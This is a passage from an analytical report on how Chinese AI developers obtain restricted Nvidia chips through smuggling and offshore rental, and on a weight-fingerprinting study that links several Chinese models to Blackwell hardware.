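An increase from six months to twelve means *s* is one half. If the interval grew to 18 months, *s* would be two-thirds. On this reading, Moonshot can use at most about as much computing power inside China as it uses abroad now. The forecast doesn't show whether the domestic half consists of legally bought H20s and H800s, Huawei's chips, smuggled chips, or a mixture.

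This is a crude estimate, because new models also depend on data, ideas and staff. Chinese developers are also finding it harder to train models on answers from more capable ones, a method called distillation, because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing it. One of the Reuters sources said this was part of the reason for GLM-5.5's delay. The sources are anonymous, and a company that expects new restrictions might exaggerate the harm in the hope of getting them relaxed.

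Even so, the forecast is evidence that smuggled chips can't quickly replace rented ones. Moonshot presumably knows what servers cost in Shenzhen, and it still expects to fall behind schedule. Replacing 10,000 rented B300s would take 1,250 servers, or $4.25 billion at the highest November price. ChinaTalk estimates China's total offshore compute at 1.03 million H100-equivalents. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025, smugglers would need more than two years to bring in that much, even if all of it went to companies that now rent abroad.

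But the forecast also suggests Moonshot could keep producing major models without any chips abroad. On 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Better design can partly make up for a lack of chips, though the performance claim is Z.AI's own.

### How the rule changes smuggling

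The rule makes it harder to rent chips abroad, which gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy smuggled ones. It can't have caused the whole price increase, because the price had already reached $2.8 million ten days before the rule took effect. More likely causes are Nvidia's limits on its cloud partners, the earlier crackdown on smugglers, and buyers' expectations of new restrictions.

Smuggled chips are also becoming harder to supply. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro have told customers there that they can't deliver existing orders. Intermediaries in these countries supplied the chips in the largest known smuggling cases. Nanos and colleagues estimate from trade records that at least $11 billion worth of AI servers reached China through this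 kind of trade in 2026. That would be roughly 27,500 servers at about $400,000 each, the middle of the price range they found. The estimate is uncertain because the customs category also includes ordinary servers.

Chips already in Southeast Asia, however, could be smuggled into China. Nanos and colleagues mention reports that operators who rented to Chinese companies are trying to sell their hardware, and that lenders have suspended financing for such projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of that firm's findings, reports that companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business since the rule. The rent for a B300 fell by 7 percent in less than a month while the price of a server in China kept rising. An operator in Johor with idle servers could therefore get several times their ordinary value by selling them to smugglers. If many operators did so, the rule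 would turn some offshore compute into smuggled chips, at least until auditors noticed or the stock ran out.

The rule may also change what Chinese companies do with the chips. In April 2026, large Chinese technology companies wanted B300s mainly for inference, according to The Next Web (2026). AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis now expects that Chinese laboratories may train at home and run their models abroad. Running models abroad is practical because a company can spread inference over many small, unconnected sites, each below the threshold. Training at home would require hundreds or thousands of matching servers in one place, so sellers who can deliver that many would be in greater demand than those with only a few.

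## Are smuggled chips scattered among small users or gathered in large clusters?

Most of the buyers outsiders have identified are small, which fits the view that smuggled chips mainly serve inference and small training runs. Most of the larger sites on record are only planned or hold chips that may be legal. But the identified buyers account for a tiny part of the trade, and scattered chips can now do much of the work of training a leading model.

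### Why inference suits smuggled chips

One or two servers can hold a complete copy of a large model, so a company that runs models for users can add capacity one server at a time. It can mix old H100 servers with new B300 ones, and neither has to wait for the other. Breakdowns also do less harm, which matters to owners who can't turn to Nvidia for help. If one of 313 servers fails during a training run, all 313 stop, but if they are answering users' questions, the other 312 carry on and the company loses only 0.3 percent of its capacity until somebody repairs the broken one.

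An inference server can also start earning money within days of arriving, whereas the first hundred servers of a training cluster are of little use for the main training run until the rest arrive.

Small training runs have much the same appeal. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose, often takes a single server. At 35 percent utilisation, eight H100s can do about 1.4 × 10^22 operations in a month. That is enough to pretrain a model with 3 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens, but only about 1/2,000 of the computation needed for a run of 3 × 10^25 operations.

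Until November 2026, a large developer like ByteDance also had little reason to do its biggest training runs on a cluster assembled from black-market servers, because it had access to tens of thousands of new, matching and fully supported Blackwell chips in Malaysia. The Next Web reported that when large Chinese technology companies looked for B300s in China in April 2026, they mainly wanted them for inference.

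ChinaTalk's doubts about the value of smuggled chips in large clusters support the same conclusion. Nvidia was more dismissive in October 2026, when it called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That understates the trade, because the chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2025 have almost a tenth of the computing power of all 30,000 Blackwell racks that Nvidia planned to ship that year.

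Using the chips "mainly" for inference and small runs could also leave enough for a large training run. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China by the end of 2025. If 90 percent of them serve inference and small runs, the other 66,000 would still be enough for a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, provided one company had them all in one place.

### The buyers on record

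Chinese universities and state bodies publish many of their purchases, so they are the easiest buyers to find. *Deep Learning* (2026), by the corporate-intelligence company WireScreen, analyses 54 procurement records from Tsinghua University, one of China's leading centres of AI research. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the university awarded contracts for A100s, H100s and the RTX 5090, a gaming card. The records mention training, fine-tuning, inference and other heavy computing.

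Some purchases are very small. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a contract to supply four A100s to a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology for a communications management platform. Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two A800s (a cut-down A100) and ten gaming cards to help control a container terminal remotely.

The armed forces buy more. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them name a chip model, including 177 that name the A100 and 58 that name the H100. Some of the A100 records may date from before October 2022, when it was still legal to sell the chip to China. Military units often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur, which made the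 purchase look domestic.

Some of this work is not AI. One cyber unit that wanted servers with A100-class chips required them to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Each chip can try its own list of guesses, so the chips need almost no networking between them.

In the largest contract WireScreen found, the National University of Defense Technology agreed to pay the distributor Digital China 396 million yuan (about $55 million) for a cluster of 474 nodes (individual computers). The university has been on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, since 2015. The price is about $116,000 per node, less than half the usual price of an eight-H100 server, so the nodes probably had older chips or fewer of them. If each had eight A100s, the cluster would have about as much computing power as 1,200 H100s.

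Resellers handle bigger lots, though some of their stock may never be used by anyone in China. WireScreen found that a dealer in Foshan advertised a single B300 server in September 2026 and 80 of them, or 640 chips, in October. The 80 servers were in Malaysia, and the dealer planned to send them through Hong Kong to Russia or wherever else a buyer wanted them. WireScreen didn't confirm that the dealer sold the servers.

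The known buyers look like the scattered market that the more moderate camp describes, but they represent very little of the trade. C4ADS found Chinese universities and institutes buying 56 restricted chips in about six months. That is 0.04 percent of the roughly 140,000 that Epoch AI estimates entered China in an average half-year of 2025. Even if the true number were a hundred times higher because C4ADS missed purchases, it would be only 4 percent. Private companies, the most likely owners of any large cluster, don't have to publish tenders.

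Small customers can also share a large cluster, so a long list of small users doesn't prove that the chips are scattered. WireScreen describes a 20-million-yuan agreement under which the army's Joint Logistics Support Force buys hours of GPU time from Paratera, a Chinese company that sells computing power. That would rent about nine B300 servers for a year at the April 2026 price in China. The army never takes delivery of a chip, and the servers it uses may be in a hall with hundreds of others. If the hall had a network suited to training, a cloud company could rent it to two hundred small customers one month and to one model developer the next.

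### Plans, loans and chips in operation

The next table lists cases of very different sizes. The two counts marked "about" assume eight accelerators in each server or module.

| Case | Possible size | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai | 115,000 Hopper chips | Approved plans |
| Century Litong and Century Longteng | About 6,100 chips | Lease and loan records; the chips may be legal |
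| Three companies linked to Alice Huang | About 3,200 chips | Company filings |
| Defence university cluster | 474 nodes, chips unknown | Awarded contract |
| Shanghai rack | 72 GB300 chips | Serial number in a loan filing |
| China Telecom's network | 32 B300 chips | Detected through monitoring systems |
| Shanghai Maritime University | 2 A800s and 10 gaming cards | Tender, not yet awarded |

The more chips a case involves, the weaker the evidence tends to be that banned chips are in place. None of these cases is a confirmed working cluster of thousands of smuggled chips. The best-known candidate, a Blackwell cluster that DeepSeek reportedly uses, rests on different evidence.

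#### Xinjiang and Qinghai

Bloomberg reported on 9 July 2025, based on investment approvals, tenders and company filings, that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in China's western deserts. Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved 39 such data centres in the last quarter of 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. Bloomberg also confirmed a construction site in Yiwu County, in the Gobi Desert. The expected customers were large language model developers such as DeepSeek.

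Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that about 70 percent of the planned capacity, or some 80,500 H100s and H200s, was meant for a single location. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* describes the site as a state-backed compound in Xinjiang, where solar, wind and coal power are plentiful. If one company could use all 80,500 chips together, it could complete a training run of more than 4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

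RCR Wireless reports that US officials doubted China could get so many banned chips. Their doubts were reasonable. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 169,000 chips in 2024, so the plans would have used two-thirds of a year's smuggled supply, and the main compound alone would have used almost half. Other buyers in China were also competing for the same chips.

The documents show what investors intended to buy, and investors had reasons to make ambitious plans. A local government is more likely to approve a project that promises the best chips on the market, and getting permission costs much less than buying 80,500 H100s. But even if most of the chips never came, an empty data centre with enough power could house a large lot of smuggled servers, and since August 2026 it could also receive some H200s legally.

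#### China Telecom

In October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava reported 32 B300 chips on the network of China Telecom, a Chinese state-owned phone and internet company. Lava spotted them through monitoring systems connected to that network, according to Liu in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*. That many chips would fit in four eight-GPU servers.

The number is tiny, but this kind of evidence is rare. Loan papers and contracts show that somebody owned or ordered chips, while a monitoring system suggests that the chips were installed and switched on, though it doesn't show who was using them or what for. As Tom's Hardware notes, Lava couldn't tell where the chips were. China Telecom sells network connections to other companies, so the chips could belong to a customer and could conceivably be outside China.

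Thirty-two is also a poor estimate of how many chips exist, because Lava's method can find chips only if their monitoring system is visible to outsiders. A careful owner would keep a large training cluster on a closed network, where the method would miss it.

#### Companies linked to Alice Huang

The largest public record of AI hardware that appears to have been bought, not just planned, concerns companies tied to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) counts up to 764 servers and modules, made up of the 512 servers in Century Litong's leases, described earlier, and 252 "AI computing modules" that a related company, Wuhu Century Longteng, pledged to Ping An Bank in April 2026 for a $70 million loan. The loan comes to about $278,000 per module, so a module is probably a whole server or an eight-accelerator board.

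The records also list $31 million of networking equipment. Zhao and colleagues estimated that a two-level network costs $4,400 per chip, so connecting 6,100 chips for training would cost about $27 million. Somebody who only wanted to rent out separate servers would hardly need to spend so much. If the 6,100 chips were H100s in one building, they would be slightly more than a developer needs for a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. But they may not have been in one building, since the Wuhu company's papers give no location for its 252 modules.

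It also isn't clear that the chips were banned. Century Litong was one of Nvidia's preferred cloud partners, so it had legal ways to buy Nvidia hardware. The computing speed in one lease fits either the H100 or the once-legal H800. The leases began in May 2024, about seven months after legal H800 sales ended, so any H800s would have been old stock or second-hand. In one deal, 128 servers were worth $57 million, about $445,000 each. A customer of the broker William paid a similar price, $400,000 per server, for smuggled H100s in 2024, but H800s may have cost as much once legal sales ended.

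Hindustan Times' *3 China companies linked to Alice Huang procured 400 Nvidia AI servers* (2026) relays a later report that traced the 400 servers through company filings to firms in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. Wuhu is in Anhui, so some of these servers may also be among Reuters' 764. The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026.

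If these chips were smuggled, then several thousand smuggled chips can end up with one group of companies. The group would still rent them out, so a large cluster would serve scattered users.

### Training with scattered chips

The inference view rests on the assumption that chips fit only for inference contribute little to training leading models. That was nearly true when almost all training was pretraining. It is less true now because training also includes reinforcement learning, where much of the work is generating answers, which is inference.

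Figures from DeepSeek allow a rough estimate of how much. In February 2025, the company reported that each of its eight-H800 servers wrote about 14,800 tokens a second for users. Its V3 model has 37 billion active parameters, and writing a token takes about two operations for each, so a server was using only about 7 percent of its peak 8-bit speed. Chips that write text spend most of their time fetching weights from memory. In pretraining, the same kind of chip reached about 22 percent of its 8-bit speed. Learning from a token takes about six operations per active parameter, including the first pass through the model:

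time to write a token : time to learn from it ≈ 2 ÷ 7% : 6 ÷ 22% ≈ 29 : 27

By this estimate, about half of the chips' time goes into writing answers. The share rises if the developer discards some answers, which is common because the model learns little from problems it always or never solves. OpenRLHF is a widely used open-source program for this kind of training, and its developers put the share at about 80 percent.

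How much this matters depends on how large a part of training reinforcement learning is. The published figures from 2025 vary enormously.

| Model | Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining | Its share of the total | Writing answers, as a share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 5.5% | 5% | 3–4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | over 10% | over 9% | at least 5–7% |
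| Grok 4, July 2025 | roughly equal | about half | 25–40% |

DeepSeek used about 147,000 chip-hours to turn V3 into R1, compared with about 2.7 million for pretraining V3. The V3.2 figure covers all training after pretraining. For Grok 4, xAI said only that it had done reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", so the last row is approximate.

A developer could move a quarter or more of its training to chips that are useless for pretraining if it followed the Grok 4 pattern, but much less if it followed DeepSeek's 2025 pattern. However, the tightly connected part of R1's training was also small. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for it, about the same number of chips as in the purchase order for 512 B200s in the Supermicro case.

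#### How far apart the chips can be

The groups of chips that generate answers need only occasional copies of the new weights. For a trillion-parameter model, sending a one-terabyte copy over a 10-gigabit link takes 13 minutes. A 20,000-token answer is far smaller, at less than a tenth of a megabyte if each token is stored as a four-byte number. Each group only has to be big enough to hold the model, which here means one B200 server or two H100 servers. The groups can be in different cities and contain different types of chips.

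Delay is a greater problem than bandwidth. While the weights are on their way, the main cluster continues to train, so the answers it receives come from a slightly outdated model. Developers correct for this by giving each answer, or each token in it, a weight:

weight = probability under the current model ÷ probability under the model that wrote it

If the current model is half as likely to write a given answer as the model that wrote it, the answer counts half as much. Developers usually cap the weight so that a few odd answers can't dominate. The same correction helps with mixed hardware, because two kinds of chip round numbers differently and so give slightly different probabilities for the same text. The correction works less well as the delay grows, because a growing share of the answers are ones the current model would hardly ever write.

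In 2025, the American company Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Volunteers' machines in many places generated the answers, and a central cluster adjusted the weights. The method worked, but INTELLECT-2 improved only slightly on the open model Prime Intellect started from. The volunteers also had far fewer chips than a large company would use.

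Developers can use scattered chips even more easily to make synthetic data, which is text generated by one model to train another. The model generating the text doesn't change, so developers don't have to send out new weights. At DeepSeek's February 2025 speed, about 130 servers could generate 14.8 trillion tokens in 90 days, as much text as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. DeepSeek reached that speed by connecting 18 servers at a time, so isolated servers would be slower. Developers also wouldn't want to train only on text from another model, but around a thousand chips could still add a great deal to a training set.

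A company with only scattered chips can't pretrain a large model, but it may not have to. It can download a leading open model and start with reinforcement learning, which needs one moderately large cluster to adjust the weights.

### Smuggled chips that free legal ones

Even a smuggled chip that does nothing but answer users' questions can add to training, if it takes over work that a better-connected legal chip was doing. As long as a company has fewer smuggled chips than it needs for its users, and all its chips are equally fast:

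legal chips left for training = legal chips − (chips needed for users − smuggled chips)

Suppose a company has 10,000 H800s and needs 4,000 chips to serve its users, which leaves 6,000 for training. If it buys 3,000 smuggled chips and uses them only for inference, it has 9,000 H800s for training, or 50 percent more, even if the smuggled chips are spread across fifty buildings.

DeepSeek's figures suggest that the effect can be substantial. It reported that on one day in February 2025 it used up to 2,224 H800s to serve its users, slightly more than the 2,048 it had used to train V3. It also said that it used fewer servers for inference at night, when demand was low, and used the rest for research and training, so its chips could move between inference and training within hours.

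The same thing can happen across companies, though it is harder to measure. If small cloud firms rent smuggled servers to businesses that want to run models, those businesses compete less for the legal chips that a developer might rent for training.

The argument works only if the freed chips are good at training, and many of China's legal chips are not. Chinese customers bought large numbers of H20s, which are good at inference but compute slowly. Moving 1,000 H20s from inference to a training cluster would add only about 150 H100-equivalents, even if engineers could connect them well.

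A company that owns both H20s and smuggled H100s and B200s would do better to serve users on the H20s and train on the smuggled chips, the reverse of what the inference view describes. The companies that wanted B300s for inference in April 2026 may have had more users than their H20s could serve, or no large cluster to put the B300s in. A large developer has good reason to train on the best chips it can get, while a university or small cloud firm with a few smuggled servers can't divide its chips this way.

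## Were leading Chinese models trained on smuggled chips?

Four leading Chinese developers very probably used Blackwell chips to train models they released in 2026. No Chinese company can realistically import these chips legally, but the developers could have used them in data centres abroad, so the chips weren't necessarily smuggled. The evidence that the chips were inside China is most specific for DeepSeek, and it comes from anonymous sources.

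### The report on DeepSeek

The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*, published in December 2025, cites six people with knowledge of the matter. They said DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips smuggled into China.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* describes the scheme in more detail. Shell companies bought enough servers to fill a data centre in Southeast Asia and installed them to specification. Contractors for the server makers then inspected the site and confirmed that it complied with the export rules. After they left, the smugglers took the data centre apart and moved the servers to China, reportedly in suitcases. They and their clients preferred eight-GPU servers to NVL72 racks because the servers are easier to move discreetly.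 Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) does not name the countries.

The least convincing detail is that the hardware was carried in suitcases. A cluster of 2,500 chips needs 313 servers. At 140 kilograms each, they weigh about 44 tonnes, enough to fill some 1,900 suitcases of 23 kilograms. Couriers could have carried the accelerators, which are the most valuable parts and make up only some of that weight, but freight would have been far simpler for the rest.

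Nvidia replied that it hadn't seen "any substantiation" or received tips about "phantom datacenters" that smugglers had built to deceive it and its partners. It called such smuggling "far-fetched" but said it pursues every tip. Nvidia could speak only to what it knew, and parts of the story have since become more believable. Three months later, US prosecutors brought the Supermicro case, in which a Southeast Asian firm also allegedly posed as the end user. But neither that case nor the rack in Shanghai is known to have involved dismantling a finished data centre, so the claim that smugglers did this still depends on The Information's sources.

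The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reports a second account, which a US official gave Reuters in February 2026. The official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, and that the US government believed the chips were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which would mean they had been smuggled. The official wouldn't say how DeepSeek had obtained them, and expected the company to remove technical traces of American chips before releasing the model. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek didn't respond. The official may have had separate intelligence or may have relied partly on the same people as The Information, so the two accounts don't necessarily confirm each other.

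### What DeepSeek has disclosed

DeepSeek has been fairly open about the chips behind its older models. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the company's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s for V3, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. Since the H800 was once legal to sell in China, V3 may not have needed any smuggled chips.

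CSIS points out that DeepSeek would have had a reason to lie if it had used H100s, since admitting it would have meant confessing to a breach of US law. But V3's design supports the company's account, because many of its technical improvements are most useful on chips with slow links, such as the H800.

DeepSeek may have had other chips besides those it used for V3. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, reported that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 50,000 Hopper chips. At least 10,000 of them were supposedly H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell in China. Some Chinese media also reported that DeepSeek trained R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, on H100s.

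DeepSeek published its V3.2 paper on 2 December 2025, about a week before The Information's story. In it, the company said it planned to catch up with leading models in general knowledge by "scaling up the pre-training compute", as Tom's Hardware notes. DeepSeek evidently expected to have more computing power soon, but the paper doesn't show where it would come from.

### What US officials say about Moonshot

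In July 2026, the US government made a similar accusation against Moonshot AI, which had just released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (China Money Network, 2026). *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) reports that Kratsios cited US intelligence sources.

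Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reports that, according to the US government, Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and also rented time on foreign clouds. Ferreira adds in the headline that the company got around both US export controls and Chinese import controls.

Whether Moonshot bought or rented the systems matters legally. Renting abroad was generally lawful until November 2026, but if Moonshot bought the chips through a subsidiary in Thailand, the seller needed a US licence even before the new remote-access rule. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, therefore oversimplified when he told the news agency AFP that "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it".

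Chinese import controls apply only to goods that enter China. If Ferreira's headline is accurate, at least some of Moonshot's chips entered China, and those would count as smuggled. But the public statements don't show how Moonshot divided K3's training between the systems it bought and the ones it rented.

In late July, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot was looking for more Blackwells to train its next model, K4, which it planned to make much larger than K3.

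### How a model's weights can reveal a chip

For almost a year, outsiders had only anonymous sources and official statements to go on. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit group Unemployment Labs, published the group's study of the models' weights. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* looks for traces of the random numbers from which each model started.

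Every weight needs a starting value before training begins. In PyTorch, the framework most developers use, an algorithm called Philox generates these values on the GPU. Philox calculates the random-looking values from a single number, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same values.

A GPU fills billions of weights quickly by dividing the job among many small parallel workers, called threads. Each thread has its own sequence of numbers and writes them at regular intervals:

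position of a thread's *r*-th number = thread's own number + (*r* − 1) × total number of threads

In Owen's example with small teams, the first thread fills positions 1, 41 and 81 when there are 40 threads. With 48 threads, it writes the same three numbers in positions 1, 49 and 97.

The total number of threads depends on the chip. For a large block of weights, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors.

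| Chip | Cores | Threads | Where the first thread's second number goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 (server version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 | Position 270,337 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | Position 303,105 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | Position 311,297 |

By the formula, an H100 and a B200 with the same seed agree only on the first 270,336 positions, where each thread writes its first number. That is less than 0.03 percent of a block of a billion weights, so anyone who can recover enough of the original arrangement can tell which group of chips produced it.

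Training overwrites most of the starting values of a model's weights, but some survive. A language model has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, and developers reserve some tokens that never appear in the training text. The rows for these tokens can keep their starting values almost exactly. Other weights only faintly resemble their starting values after training.

DePue's software tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout to find the ones that best matched the surviving values. It then tested the best combination, without adjusting it, on weights it had kept out of the search.

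With so many attempts, some coincidences are inevitable. The study measures the strength of each match in sigmas, a unit for how far a result stands out from ordinary random variation. When comparing two long lists of numbers, the strength is roughly:

sigmas ≈ correlation × √(number of weights compared)

A faint trace can still be strong evidence, because a correlation of just 1 percent across 25 million weights would give 50 sigmas. By the study's estimate, the largest chance result in 6 trillion attempts would be about 8 sigmas. The strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell models ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigmas, and the weakest individual test in the study reaches 20. Luck is therefore not a serious explanation. A flaw in the method would be more plausible, so the checks on known hardware matter more than the size of these numbers.

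### Checks on known hardware

DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and its results matched the named hardware for all 24. One of them was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia said in its technical report that it used the GB200 for one phase of training, and the method gave a count of 152 cores, which is consistent with that chip.

Twenty-four correct answers are reassuring but not conclusive by themselves, because a method that was wrong 12 percent of the time would still get all 24 right about one time in twenty.

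Tests on real chips are stronger evidence. Antipov (2026) reports in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* that DePue ran ordinary PyTorch on a B300 and tried to recreate 469 rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The B300 reproduced 461 of them with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 were bit-for-bit identical. An H100 couldn't reproduce them. Only 13 rows had survived for Kimi K3, and a GB200 reproduced all 13 from the seed DePue had recovered.

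One other chip, AMD's MI300X, can leave the same pattern as a Blackwell chip. DePue confirmed that it does so when set to use only 148 or 152 of its cores. But AMD and Nvidia chips sometimes round the same calculation slightly differently. Owen reports that the study found 377 surviving values in V4-Flash where the two should differ. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 of these cases and AMD's in none.

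The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. DePue thinks it very unlikely that these were trained on AMD chips either, because a lab would have had to restrict every chip in a cluster in an unusual way for no obvious reason. Using AMD chips wouldn't clear the labs of suspicion anyway, since the MI300X is also restricted from export to China.

### Which models match Blackwell

Besides DeepSeek and Moonshot, the study found Blackwell patterns in models from the Shanghai start-up MiniMax and from Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay.

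| Developer | Latest earlier Hopper model in the study's summary | Blackwell models | Matching chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash, April 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| | | V4-Pro, April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| | | Kimi K3.1-Pro, November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 | B200 or B300 |
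| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |

The six models may represent only five large training runs. K3.1-Pro started from the same seed as K3, so it may be K3 with more post-training. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, which was posted six weeks before K3, shows the company partway through its move from Hopper chips to newer ones. Most of the model's weights date from the Hopper period, but one small part matches a B200 or B300.

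The newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, StepFun and Z.AI (called Zhipu in the study) all match Hopper and show no sign of Blackwell. DePue found no Nvidia pattern in LongCat-2.0, which Meituan says it trained on domestic chips. That is consistent with Meituan's claim, but a missing pattern can't show which chips the company used.

A Hopper match doesn't mean the lab's chips were legal. The H800 has the same number of cores as the H100 and H200, so the method can't distinguish a model trained on H800s bought legally in 2023 from one trained on smuggled H100s. Epoch AI estimates that about half the chips smuggled into China in 2025 were not Blackwells. The study can't detect that kind of smuggling, and it can't test models whose weights are private.

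### How large the training runs were

DePue estimated the number of chips in each run using the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, again at 35 percent utilisation. The estimates assume pretraining took two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. The last column converts the chip counts at 2.3 H100s per Blackwell chip.

| Model | Blackwell chips, best estimate | Possible range | Best estimate in H100-equivalents |
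| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | 2,300–3,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | 4,600–5,800 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | 4,600–6,900 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | 1,200–1,400 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | 2,500–3,800 |

As a check, DePue applied the same arithmetic to DeepSeek-V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 H800s, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. The other estimates are less certain. DeepSeek published its token count, but DePue had to estimate the other labs' counts, according to *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints* (Abhinav, 2026).

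The published figures also vary. Antipov, writing four days after the study came out, gives about 4,500 chips for Kimi K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and 12,000 for all five runs (range 7,000 to 22,000). The best estimates in the table total between 6,600 and 9,250. Antipov may have used a different version of the study. DePue describes confidence in these numbers as low.

#### Reworking the figure for Kimi K3

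K3 is a good test because one important input is public. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, of which about 104.2 billion are active for each token. Moonshot didn't disclose how many tokens it used, or how many chips of which kind. If it used 20 trillion tokens, the run took:

6 × 1.042 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 ≈ 1.25 × 10^25 operations

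At 35 percent of its 16-bit speed, a B200 performs about 5.1 × 10^21 operations in 75 days, so the run would have needed about 2,450 chips. At 35 percent of its 8-bit speed, half as many would have been enough.

| Training tokens | Operations | Chips, 16-bit | Chips, 8-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 trillion | 1.25 × 10^25 | 2,450 | 1,230 |
| 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3,700 | 1,840 |
| 40 trillion | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4,900 | 2,450 |

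DePue's estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 chips fits a 16-bit training run on about 16 to 24 trillion tokens, and Antipov's estimate of 4,500 chips fits a 16-bit run on about 37 trillion. These token counts are all plausible, since DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion for V3 in 2024. The difference between the two estimates could therefore come entirely from the amount of training text.

#### Compared with the largest American runs

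By this estimate, pretraining K3 took between 60 and 120 percent as many operations as pretraining GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. K3 is a much better model because developers have since learned to use computation far more efficiently.

American companies rarely publish the size of their largest training runs, so any comparison is rough. Epoch AI's work on decentralised training, discussed earlier, implies that training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took around 3 × 10^26 operations, 12 to 24 times as many as K3. A run of 10^27 operations would be 40 to 80 times the size of K3's.

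The difference in hardware is larger still. Even 4,500 Blackwell chips equal only about 10,000 H100s, or 0.7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power. All five Chinese runs therefore belong in or near the smallest of the three cluster classes, which has thousands of H100-equivalents.

Smugglers could easily have supplied enough chips for a run this size. If half of the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI thinks were smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, all five runs together would have used 5 to 7 percent of them, by DePue's best estimates. The cost wouldn't have been prohibitive either. DePue assumed $70,000 per chip, based on a Wall Street Journal report about ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia, and a smuggled B300 server cost about $71,000 per chip in China in late 2025. At either price, the 2,500 chips at the top of the estimate for V4-Pro would have cost less than $180 million. SemiAnalysis thought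 DeepSeek and High-Flyer had already spent $1.63 billion on servers by early 2025.

### From starting values to training

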